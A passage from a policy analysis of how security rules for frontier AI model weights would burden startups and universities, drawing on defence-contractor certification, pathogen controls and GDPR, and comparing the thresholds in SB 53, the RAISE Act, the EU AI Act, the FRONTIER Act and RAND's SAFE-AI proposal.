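| Level 2 outside assessment, every three years | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3 extra security work, at the start | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 extra security work, each year | $0.5 million | $4.1 million |

DefenseScoop reported the Level 1 estimates, and an article on Jivoo gives those for Level 2. The cost of proving compliance is almost entirely fixed at both levels. At Level 1 the small firm pays more than the larger one, presumably because it has to hire help. The Level 2 assessment would cost a small firm with revenue of $5 million about 0.7 per cent of its revenue each year, compared with about 0.008 per cent for a larger firm with revenue of $500 million.

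In the Level 3 estimates, which include the security work itself, the larger firm pays about eight times as much as the small one because it has more computers and people to protect. If the larger firm is a hundred times the size, the small firm still bears the heavier burden relative to its size. A "small" firm here can be fairly large, since the government counts some manufacturers with more than 1,000 employees as small businesses.

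The department's cost estimates for Levels 1 and 2 cover the assessment but not the security measures. The department counted only what the new rule added, as is usual, and reasoned that the cost of the measures "should already have been incurred" because the older rules required them. But the 2019 audits had shown that many contractors had not put the measures in place. A small supplier that had declared its compliance without achieving it now has to pay for both the measures and the assessment.

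The Department of Defense estimates that its CMMC rule will affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. In *Final CMMC Rule Takes Effect on November 10, 2025*, the law firm Cohen Seglias expects over 60 per cent of participants to need only Level 1, which carries the lightest duties.

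It is too early to know how many firms the scheme will drive away. Friedman (2025) reported in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* that the department chose a three-year phase-in partly to limit the cost to small firms. According to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, the scheme is expected to apply to 1,104 small firms in the first year, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 from the fourth. On that schedule, fewer than 1 in 200 of the small firms it will eventually cover would have faced it by November 2026.

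Small firms were leaving defence work long before certification existed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of small businesses with defence contracts fell by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2020, while the money going to them rose. Certification can't have caused most of this decline, though critics of security rules sometimes cite it, and much of the period came before the 2017 deadline. Mergers and the government's preference for fewer, larger contracts are at least as plausible explanations.

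Mitch and colleagues make the most direct claim about startups. They write that many businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, report that these rules and those for classified information are significant barriers to federal contracting. They add that small firms often lack security staff and must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training after the initial expense. Their evidence is an article in the magazine *Governing* and a law firm's note on its clients' difficulties. They did not survey startups themselves, so their evidence shows that firms complain about the rules but not how many stayed out of federal contracting because of them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024) is similar evidence. The office represents small firms within the federal government, and it sent the Defense Department a letter about their concerns when the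 department proposed the scheme.

A company that gives up defence work can usually sell to other customers, so a firm that leaves the defence market hasn't necessarily closed. Under a mandatory law on model weights, a developer above the threshold couldn't avoid the duty by changing customers. It would have to train smaller models, publish its weights if the law allowed that, or move its business out of the law's reach. The same cost could therefore cause fewer exits than in defence, because leaving is harder, but each exit would matter more.

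### Flexible standards and slow approvals

Regulators can try to help small organisations by stating what security must achieve and letting each organisation choose how to achieve it. American rules for chemical plants took this approach, setting 18 performance standards and requiring a plan specific to each site. Flexibility lets a small firm choose the cheapest measure that works, but the firm still has to assess the risks, write the plan and defend it to an inspector. Smaller health care providers struggled with the risk assessments required by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, because they lacked the expertise.

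One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt. A flexible standard for model weights might therefore replace one fixed cost with another. A startup would not have to hire RAND's minimum of 24 security staff for SL3, but it would need someone who could convince a regulator that a smaller team was enough. Publishing an example of an acceptable plan would help more than flexibility alone.

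FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, shows that delay can matter as much as cost. It sorts services into low, moderate and high tiers by how much harm a breach could do. The Government Accountability Office reported in January 2024 that agencies and cloud providers put the cost of authorisation at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Part of the variation came from differences in what they counted, so the range does not show how cost varies with a provider's size.

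FedRAMP also struggled to process the growing number of applications, and some agencies used services it had not approved. Delays in approval are hardest on a startup with no revenue, whatever the official cost of the assessment. A law on model weights would cause such delays only if it required approval before a developer could train or release a model. It could avoid them by having a regulator check compliance afterwards.

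### What pathogen rules did to research

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison for universities. The American government restricts who may hold "select agents", a list that includes anthrax and Ebola. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress passed two laws that expanded the controls. Laboratories had to register, admit inspectors and submit their staff to security checks. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that by the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities were registered and over 13,000 people had approved access.

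Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research before and after the laws. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, traced who had written them with whom, and set the number of papers against the research money awarded. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. Morse gives the results per million dollars of funding:

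| Organism | Papers before 2002 | Papers after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But a paper on the unregulated bacterium also became about 1.5 times as expensive. Dividing by that increase leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola. These are better estimates of the increase specific to the regulated organisms, although one bacterium is a weak basis for comparison.

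Morse disputes that the rules caused the whole increase. The study did not consider what kind of research scientists were doing, and experiments on animals in high-security laboratories had become more expensive. Universities had also begun to charge more of their researchers' salaries to grants. That change should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, so the comparison already allows for some of it. His point about the kind of research is harder to answer. Funding for defence against bioterrorism rose sharply after 2001, and a million dollars spent on testing a vaccine in monkeys produces fewer papers than a million spent on basic laboratory work. Morse isn't neutral, since he worked for the agency that enforced the rules and co-chaired the committee behind the first version. Still, his objection is sound, and nobody has separated the effect of the rules from the effect of the change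 in research.

Even at the lower figure, a paper cost 1.5 times as much, so each dollar bought about a third less research. That is a larger effect than the 5 to 20 per cent slowdown in researchers' work that the rough budget for AI developers assumed under SL4. The assumption is too optimistic if security rules caused most of the Ebola result, but about right if they caused a quarter of it.

The study gives much less support to the claim that security rules concentrate research in a few institutions. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported that anthrax papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, but Dias and colleagues also found more papers, authors and newcomers after 2002. More organisations took part, and they worked together more. Dias and colleagues had expected research to gather around a few gatekeeper institutions, but it did not. Author turnover was higher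 than among *Klebsiella* researchers, so many newcomers did not stay. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

The new funding probably explains much of this growth. The study shows that a field can expand under costly security rules when funding grows fast enough, but not how many institutions would have joined without the rules. It also counts organisations by the affiliations listed on papers, and a university can appear on a paper about anthrax without keeping any anthrax.

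### Why some laboratories gave up

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, looked at the institutions that had to comply. They spoke with a limited number of researchers, safety officers, public health and veterinary laboratories, and companies that develop drugs and vaccines, mostly about the 2012 and 2017 rule changes. They did not try to measure how common each problem was.

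Interviews suggest that the cost of physical security was a major reason many universities, diagnostic laboratories and companies closed their select-agent programmes. It also deterred others from starting one. Many laboratories had let their registration lapse after an earlier update to the rules in 2005. The 2012 rules required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to have three physical barriers, an alarm system and guards or police who could arrive within 15 minutes. Maintaining the equipment cost about as much as buying and installing it, so a grant that paid only for construction would have covered about half the total cost.

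These closures do not necessarily contradict Dias and colleagues. Their study appeared in 2010, before the stricter rules. A field can also gain authors while some laboratories give up the pathogens. But counting the organisations that publish papers could miss the loss of places where scientists can do the regulated work.

Some institutions paid almost nothing for the 2012 upgrade because they already had strict security. The Defense Department had required it of institutions it funded, and some universities had installed it voluntarily. An AI developer already at SL3 would likewise pay almost nothing extra to comply with an SL3 rule.

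The layout of a laboratory also affected its costs. Many universities rearranged their space so that fewer people needed access to the most dangerous agents. Public health and veterinary laboratories often couldn't, because their staff tested for many diseases in shared open rooms. They would have had to vet nearly everyone, and several gave up their registration or their work with the most dangerous agents. A startup where every engineer handles the weights resembles these laboratories, even if it has few employees. Vetting could cost more than $2,000 a person, which is close to what the rough budget assumed for SL3.

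Small and mid-sized drug developers stayed in the field by paying contract research organisations to do the experiments that involved dangerous agents. At least one large pharmaceutical company closed some of its own secure laboratories and hired contractors too. The contractors could spread the fixed cost over many clients, and the government ultimately paid most of it through higher charges on its contracts. This is a more hopeful precedent for AI startups, but they would need a provider with suitable facilities, and most would have no government customer to cover the cost.

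The rules also caused delays, because security checks took one to a few months for American citizens and could take much longer for foreigners. Until new employees had clearance, an approved colleague had to escort them in restricted areas. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay people who were still waiting for clearance. AI developers also recruit abroad, and slow checks could make them lose good candidates too.

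Outside researchers also lost access as many institutions cut back or ended programmes for visiting scientists, partly because each host wanted to clear visitors itself, even those already approved at home. The same could happen to academics who study frontier models inside the companies that own them. A weight-security law that applied only to those companies would impose no compliance costs on universities, but they could still lose their best opportunity to do this research. Legislators could reduce the harm by letting one developer accept another's background checks.

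Despite these complaints, few of the scientists wanted to abolish the rules. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. In an earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Many may therefore have objected mainly to how the rules worked and who paid for them.

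### Privacy law and small software companies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and changed how companies may collect and use personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which vendors supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the law took effect. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

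Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. Critics of AI regulation can cite this as an example of a rule that costs large companies money but increases their market share. The result is harder to dismiss than a trade group's complaint because the researchers observed what thousands of websites did.

But the speed of the change suggests that fixed compliance costs were not the main cause, since a vendor that cannot afford to comply with a new rule usually takes longer than a week to fail. Websites risked fines if they trusted the wrong vendor with their visitors' data, and a well-known vendor may have seemed safer. An AI startup could similarly lose customers who doubted its security.

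The overall effect also faded. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their concentration had returned roughly to their earlier levels, although the change persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Johnson and his co-authors could not determine why. Websites may have overreacted at first, or they may have relaxed when regulators issued few fines. If weak enforcement was the reason, stricter enforcement could have made the concentration last.

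Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The researchers used a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market to estimate that, in the long run, GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

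The drop in new apps matters more here than the loss of existing ones, because many apps in any store have few users and losing them makes little difference. Developers cannot predict which new apps will succeed, so when fewer people try, some apps that would have succeeded are never made. The same reasoning applies to AI laboratories, where investors fund several teams because they don't know which will catch up with the leaders.

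The size of the effect is open to dispute. An app store sells mostly the same products in Europe and elsewhere, so it is hard to find apps unaffected by the law for comparison. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules during these years, so some of the apps that disappeared after the law may have done so for unrelated reasons. Those removals would not so easily explain why the number of new apps fell by half. The estimate of lost benefits also depends on the researchers' model and leaves out the value of the privacy that users gained.

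Neither study isolates the cost of protecting data. The GDPR also restricts how companies use personal information, and some advertising businesses depended on the practices it restricted. The rise in concentration among web vendors came mainly from those that used personal data. A weight-security rule may slow research or limit how much text a model can output, but a developer could still sell the same service. Using the fall in app entry as a forecast for AI would therefore confuse the cost of security with the loss of a way to make money.

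### Compliance costs in small and large firms

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tested whether the burden of regulation falls steadily as a firm grows, as critics and defenders of AI rules often assume. It used data on the occupations employed at American workplaces between 2002 and 2014, and on how much of each occupation's work consisted of complying with rules, to calculate the share of the wage bill spent on compliance.

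The average share spent on compliance was 1.34 per cent. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so very small workplaces and the largest ones both spent a smaller share than medium-sized ones.

One likely reason is that many American rules exempt small firms or apply to them only lightly, so a growing firm takes on more duties before it is big enough to spread their cost. Exemptions and economies of scale can operate together, which would produce the same rise and fall. This fits the estimate that a strict security rule would threaten mid-sized AI developers most.

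The method misses some costs that matter for small organisations. It counts the wages of a firm's own employees but not the fees of outside lawyers, consultants or contractors. It would therefore understate compliance spending by a small defence supplier that hires a consultant to prepare for certification, or a drug company that sends its pathogen work to a contractor. The data also leave out firms that never opened because the rules put them off. The burden on small firms is therefore probably higher than the study shows, though it's hard to tell whether correcting for these omissions would remove the rise.

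An older estimate gives the opposite result. *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (Crain and Crain, 2010), a study for the SBA Office of Advocacy, put the yearly cost of federal rules at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 staff and $7,755 in those with 500 or more. Critics, including the Congressional Research Service, questioned the method. The largest part of the total came from a statistical relationship between countries' incomes and an index based partly on opinions about the quality of their regulation, which is a weak basis for estimating what any rule costs a small firm. Trebbi and his co-authors measured actual workplaces, so their result deserves more weight, even though it covers only part of the cost.

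Neither study examines security rules separately, and an average across all rules may hide those with high fixed costs. In the defence certification estimates, for example, a small firm would pay a modest amount if it needed only Level 1, but $2.7 million up front if it needed Level 3.

### What carries over to AI developers

The defence scheme is the closest match in content, since its upper level and RAND's scale are both meant to stop state-backed attackers. The department's Level 3 estimate for a small firm is about $4.2 million over three years, or $1.4 million a year. The rough estimate for an AI entrant at SL3 was $11 million to $32 million a year, but AI developers also have far more money. The defence cost would take 14 per cent of the revenue of a supplier earning $10 million a year, while the AI cost would take 3 to 10 per cent of the budget of a developer spending $333 million.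 A small defence supplier that complains of a barrier may well have a stronger case than a well-funded AI startup.

A rule for AI developers would differ from these earlier rules more in enforcement than in cost. HIPAA covers over a million organisations, and at one point its regulator had just 60 investigators. For years, defence contractors could declare their own compliance with little risk of an audit. Many small organisations in these fields may have survived strict rules partly because they didn't follow them, so their survival is weak evidence that they could have afforded to comply. A regulator overseeing a handful of AI developers could inspect every one. It could also learn each developer's circumstances and agree on suitable measures, which is hardly possible with 337,000 contractors. This close supervision would help developers meet a well-designed rule, but they would also find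 it harder to avoid a bad one.

The small number of developers also makes the effects of a weight-security law hard to measure. Researchers could detect a fall in app entry because the store had millions of apps. If a weight-security law kept out one laboratory that would have challenged the leaders, its absence would not be visible in the data. A study that found no statistically significant change in the number of frontier developers would therefore provide almost no evidence that the law was harmless.

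Investment in AI is growing quickly, as funding for anthrax research did after 2001, so new laboratories could keep appearing after a security law took effect even if the law discouraged some. A better test than counting new laboratories would examine how much security costs newcomers per dollar they raise, how long they wait for approvals, and whether developers just below the threshold stop growing.

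## Thresholds and tiers: which developers the rules reach

How much a security rule burdens new developers depends on whether it covers them and what it requires. Frontier AI laws usually select developers first by the number of operations used to train a model, then by how much the company earns or spends. None of the laws and bills compared here specifies a security level such as SL3. Some require protection that a court or regulator would have to judge good enough, while others only require developers to publish a plan and follow it.

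### What the laws require

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained the strictest security duty of the American measures. Before training a model, a developer would have needed reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access to it, suited to the model's risks, including attacks by sophisticated groups. The duty would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost over $100 million to train. A "reasonable" standard lets a small developer do less than a large one, but the small developer can't be sure it has done enough until a court rules.

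After the veto, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to a review of later bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 applies its security duty to "large frontier developers". The definitions, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, cover developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights.

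SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that protection. A newcomer that grew past $500 million in annual revenue could comply by describing modest measures, so the security duty by itself would require little more than writing them down. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, which gives it a reason to promise less. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

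New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own framework can't fail the developer for committing to too little in it. All three laws let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so developers may not have to prepare separate documents for each government.

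The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue test. The developer of such a model must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the EU's requirements. Developers that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including disloyal staff and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must then adopt the measures the code lists or others that achieve the same objectives. The third draft set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. The final code dropped the reference to RAND but kept much of the substance, so the EU's law comes closer than any other in force to requiring a set level of security. A developer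 that doesn't sign must show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

| Law or bill | Training operations | Size test for the security duty | What the developer must do about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Protect them reasonably, given the risks |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a framework and follow it |
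| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same, with an annual audit |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25 | None | Protect them adequately; the code lists measures |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a framework that meets federal minimums and follow it, with an annual audit |

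If a chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a modestly funded startup could afford. The EU's test therefore reaches many more newcomers than the American ones.

### How the FRONTIER Act would sort developers

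The security duty in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, looks much like California's. A large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a framework that includes cybersecurity for its nonpublic weights. But the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, including for security, within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

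The bill doesn't specify how strict the minimum should be. If Commerce required only a description of access controls and encryption, the duty would resemble SB 53's. If it required the equivalent of SL3 or SL4, the bill would create the first American security standard for model weights. Most of a newcomer's compliance costs therefore depend on a regulation that Commerce hasn't written yet.

The bill has three tiers:

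- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A **large frontier developer** has also, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must have a framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
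- A **very large frontier developer** has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed outside organisation must judge whether its precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Any unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer in the lowest tier would therefore have to report a theft of its weights, although the bill doesn't require it to prevent one.

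Companies often keep their training computation and spending secret, so one can only estimate where each would fall.

| Developer | Likely position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Very large | Their revenue and AI spending far exceed both amounts |
| xAI | Very large | It belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue would count |
| Safe Superintelligence | Frontier developer at most | It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had no product |
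| Mirendil, Discovery Loop | Frontier developer at most, for now | Each raised about $1.2 billion in 2026 and has had little time to spend it |
| MiniMax, Z.ai | Probably below the large tier | They recently spent $141 million and $216 million a year on research computing |
| University laboratories | Not covered | None is likely to have trained a model above 10^26 operations |

If a rule covers only developers that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, could spend $5 billion on a secret model and have no duty to protect the weights, as long as it earned less than $50 million. This exempts startups while they rely entirely on investors' money, the period that worries critics most. But the model might be as valuable to a thief as anything at OpenAI.

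Anthropic has proposed a test that would close this gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company's June framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The framework would cover Safe Superintelligence once it spent enough on research, even if it had no customers. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in yearly spending would be exempt from Anthropic's rules but would count as large under the FRONTIER Act.

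The federal bill would also cover a different set of companies than California's law. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. A developer that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $250 million a year on AI would be large only under SB 53. If Congress kept the federal bill's preemption clause, the bill's test could largely replace California's $500 million revenue test.

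The definition of spending favours newcomers that rent chips instead of buying them. It includes money that a company records as an investment, so a startup that buys $1 billion of chips for training meets the spending test at once, while one that rents the same chips meets it only after enough monthly bills have added up.

Security spending also counts toward the test. A startup that spent $750 million on research and $250 million on security over three years would meet it, while one that spent the same on research and nothing on security would not. This oddly penalizes the more careful startup, although it would already have most of the protection that the framework has to describe.

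Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the rules by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. A minority investor that doesn't control a startup isn't an affiliate, so Google's stake in Mirendil wouldn't add Google's revenue to Mirendil's. The FRONTIER Act's wording needs repair, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary", while SB 53 counts companies that control each other "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the FRONTIER Act leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly, which its sponsors almost certainly didn't intend.

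The spending test of $1 billion over 36 months, or $333 million a year, is also set at a fairly good level if the minimum is SL3. The earlier estimate, which assumed a 15 per cent profit before security costs, put the smallest developer that could survive an SL3 rule at about $130 million a year. The bill would therefore exempt nearly every developer that SL3 might force out of the market. The figure for SL4 was about $560 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 36 months. Closed developers that spend between $1 billion and $1.7 billion over 36 months would be covered but might not be able to afford SL4. Commerce could avoid this by requiring SL4 only from very large developers.

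### RAND's SAFE-AI scheme and universities

A different design could reach much smaller organisations. Mitch and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheme called SAFE-AI, in which Congress would create a regulator to prevent the theft, misuse or compromise of high-risk general-purpose models. A five-member board would sort developers into tiers by training operations alone, with no test of revenue or spending. The thresholds are only illustrations:

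| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Above 10^26 | Baseline measures plus protection against state attackers; regular audits and government attempts to break in |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 | Baseline measures; a security plan and yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Below 10^23 | Register models, meet baseline measures and certify compliance |

In a footnote, Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline could generally match SL3. The lowest tier has no lower limit, so on a literal reading a doctoral student who trained a tiny general-purpose model would need the same baseline protection as a company that spent $100 million on one. That would be hard to reconcile with their principle of proportionality. They also write that the law would apply to "select" laboratories with high-risk models, so they may have meant to exclude small projects, but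 the table doesn't exclude them.

Security would cost a university far more than the research it protects. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which puts it in the lowest tier. Training it would cost about $117,000 at the prices assumed above. RAND's minimum security team for SL3 would cost $7 million to $14 million a year, roughly 60 to 120 times as much.

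A university with dozens of AI groups could benefit from sharing one security team among all its laboratories. But if the regulator counted the whole university as the developer, RAND's 5 per cent staffing rule would require 750 security staff at an institution with 15,000 employees. The regulator would have to specify whether the developer was the university, the department or the research group.

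The SL3 limits on reading weights directly would hinder academic interpretability research. Universities also publish many of the models they train, so guarding those weights for a few months before release would achieve very little.

A university would spend less certifying its own compliance than paying for an outside audit, but a single mistake could still cost as much as the research. The scheme's example penalties start at $100,000 to $500,000 for each moderate violation, such as a gap in documentation. Mitch and colleagues would cap a developer's total fines at a share of its yearly revenue, for example 2 per cent. That cap would be $100,000 for a startup with $5 million in revenue, but $60 million for a university that takes in $3 billion from tuition, hospitals and grants, even if its AI group has a tiny budget.

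The laws now in force mostly avoid these problems because universities don't train models of that size. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research.

A revenue test, by contrast, does not exempt large universities. If a private university with a teaching hospital spent $140 million on a single training run, it could immediately become a large frontier developer under SB 53, because its total revenue would far exceed $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to cover it, since few universities could spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

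SAFE-AI could spare universities by setting a minimum threshold of perhaps 10^25 operations, or by exempting models that developers intend to publish. The middle tier also needs dividing, because it imposes the same main duties on developers whose training runs cost anywhere from about $140,000 to $140 million.

### What happens at the line

Duties jump at any threshold, so some organisations will try to stay just below it. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) measured this among French firms between 1995 and 2007. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and the study found unusually many firms just below that size and far fewer just above it.

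The three economists estimated that these laws worked like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4 per cent of French GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Part of the loss comes from productive firms that should grow but choose to stay small. Unemployment also rises when wages can't fall to absorb the extra cost.

A similar calculation applies to the FRONTIER Act. Suppose its minimum is SL3, which would cost a small developer $9 million to $26 million a year more than the security it would have bought anyway, or $27 million to $78 million over three years. If the developer earns 15 cents on each dollar of AI spending, it can cut $180 million to $520 million from its planned spending before the lost profit exceeds the saving on security. It would therefore do better to stay just under $1 billion over three years if it had planned to spend more than that but less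 than about $1.2 billion (at the low cost estimate) or $1.5 billion (at the high one).

This probably overstates the temptation. A French shop can keep 49 employees for decades, but an AI laboratory that stops growing usually falls behind, and its investors paid for the chance that it would become very large. A developer that keeps its revenue below $50 million to stay under the line gives up even more. But founders who are short of money may put off crossing the line for a few months, and a delay of that length can matter in this industry.

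A limit on training operations is easier to avoid than one on spending. A developer can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under a limit of 10^26, and lose almost nothing in quality. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares this with an American rule that makes banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large transactions into smaller ones. A developer could similarly look for accounting methods that keep each model under the limit.

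SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count any later training that a developer applies to a model along with the original run. This blocks the simplest way to evade the limit, which is to train up to it and call the rest fine-tuning. But if a startup fine-tunes another developer's open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, it isn't entirely clear whether those operations count as the startup's own. SB 1047 was clearer because it set a separate limit for fine-tuning. Either way, the size tests would exempt most such startups from the security duty.

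The time allowed for compliance may matter more than the exact dollar thresholds. Once the FRONTIER Act had been law for a year, a newly large developer would have 90 days to publish and implement a framework, hire an auditor and register. A developer can see its 36-month spending approach $1 billion, but revenue can arrive suddenly. A startup that had spent $1.5 billion might launch its first product, earn more than $50 million within a few weeks and have three months to meet the federal minimum. It could write the framework in that time, but it couldn't recruit 24 experienced security specialists or rebuild its research software.

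Finding an auditor could be another obstacle. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan commentary by amuse on X, accepts that the bill's tiers would spare small laboratories but warns that there may be too few licensed organisations to assess the very large ones. Large developers don't need a licensed organisation, but their auditors must have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and such people are scarce too. This obstacle would come from verification rather than security, and legislators could reduce it by giving new developers longer to find an auditor.

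Commerce could make the jump in requirements smaller by having a newly large developer meet the equivalent of SL2 at first and SL3 after 18 months. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, advised California to combine compute thresholds with tiers, carve-outs and exemptions. Gradual requirements are harder to write into law than a single threshold, but they give developers much less reason to stay just below it.

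### Capable models below the line

Thresholds also leave some capable models unprotected. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Yet the model was close to the best of its time on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million.

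DeepSeek published the weights, so nobody needed to steal them, but a closed developer could train a model just as cheaply. If Mirendil's account of its coding model is correct, less than $10 million of computing power was enough for a competitive model in 2026. At the prices assumed above, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so neither the American nor the European test would automatically cover such a model. Yet it could be well worth stealing if it were also good at finding software flaws.

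A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also burden many harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) favours a definition that changes as technology advances and covers only the few models that warrant exceptional rules. EU law already does something similar by defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and letting the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

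The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of inflation, training costs and improvements in efficiency, but they may only raise them. This addresses the complaint from critics of SB 1047 that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, and the threshold would then need to be lowered, which only Congress could do.

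This one-way rule helps competition, since an exempt startup knows that regulators can't extend the law to it unless it grows. But over time, the law could cover fewer of the models that matter for security. One compromise would let officials lower the threshold only for models that have shown specific dangerous capabilities in tests, and require only measures that suit the danger.

The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This test would cover some cheap, capable models that a simple count of operations misses. It would also cover some fairly small companies, so it works best when a second test limits the heavier duties to developers that can afford them.

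### Testing the model or the company

A compute threshold lets a developer plan its security in advance, because the developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins. The number of operations also bears some relation to a model's capabilities, while a company's revenue may come from businesses unrelated to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the SB 1047 critic Fei-Fei Li, recommended compute thresholds over other measures of cost but described them as working best in combination with other tests. It generally opposed thresholds based only on a developer's size.

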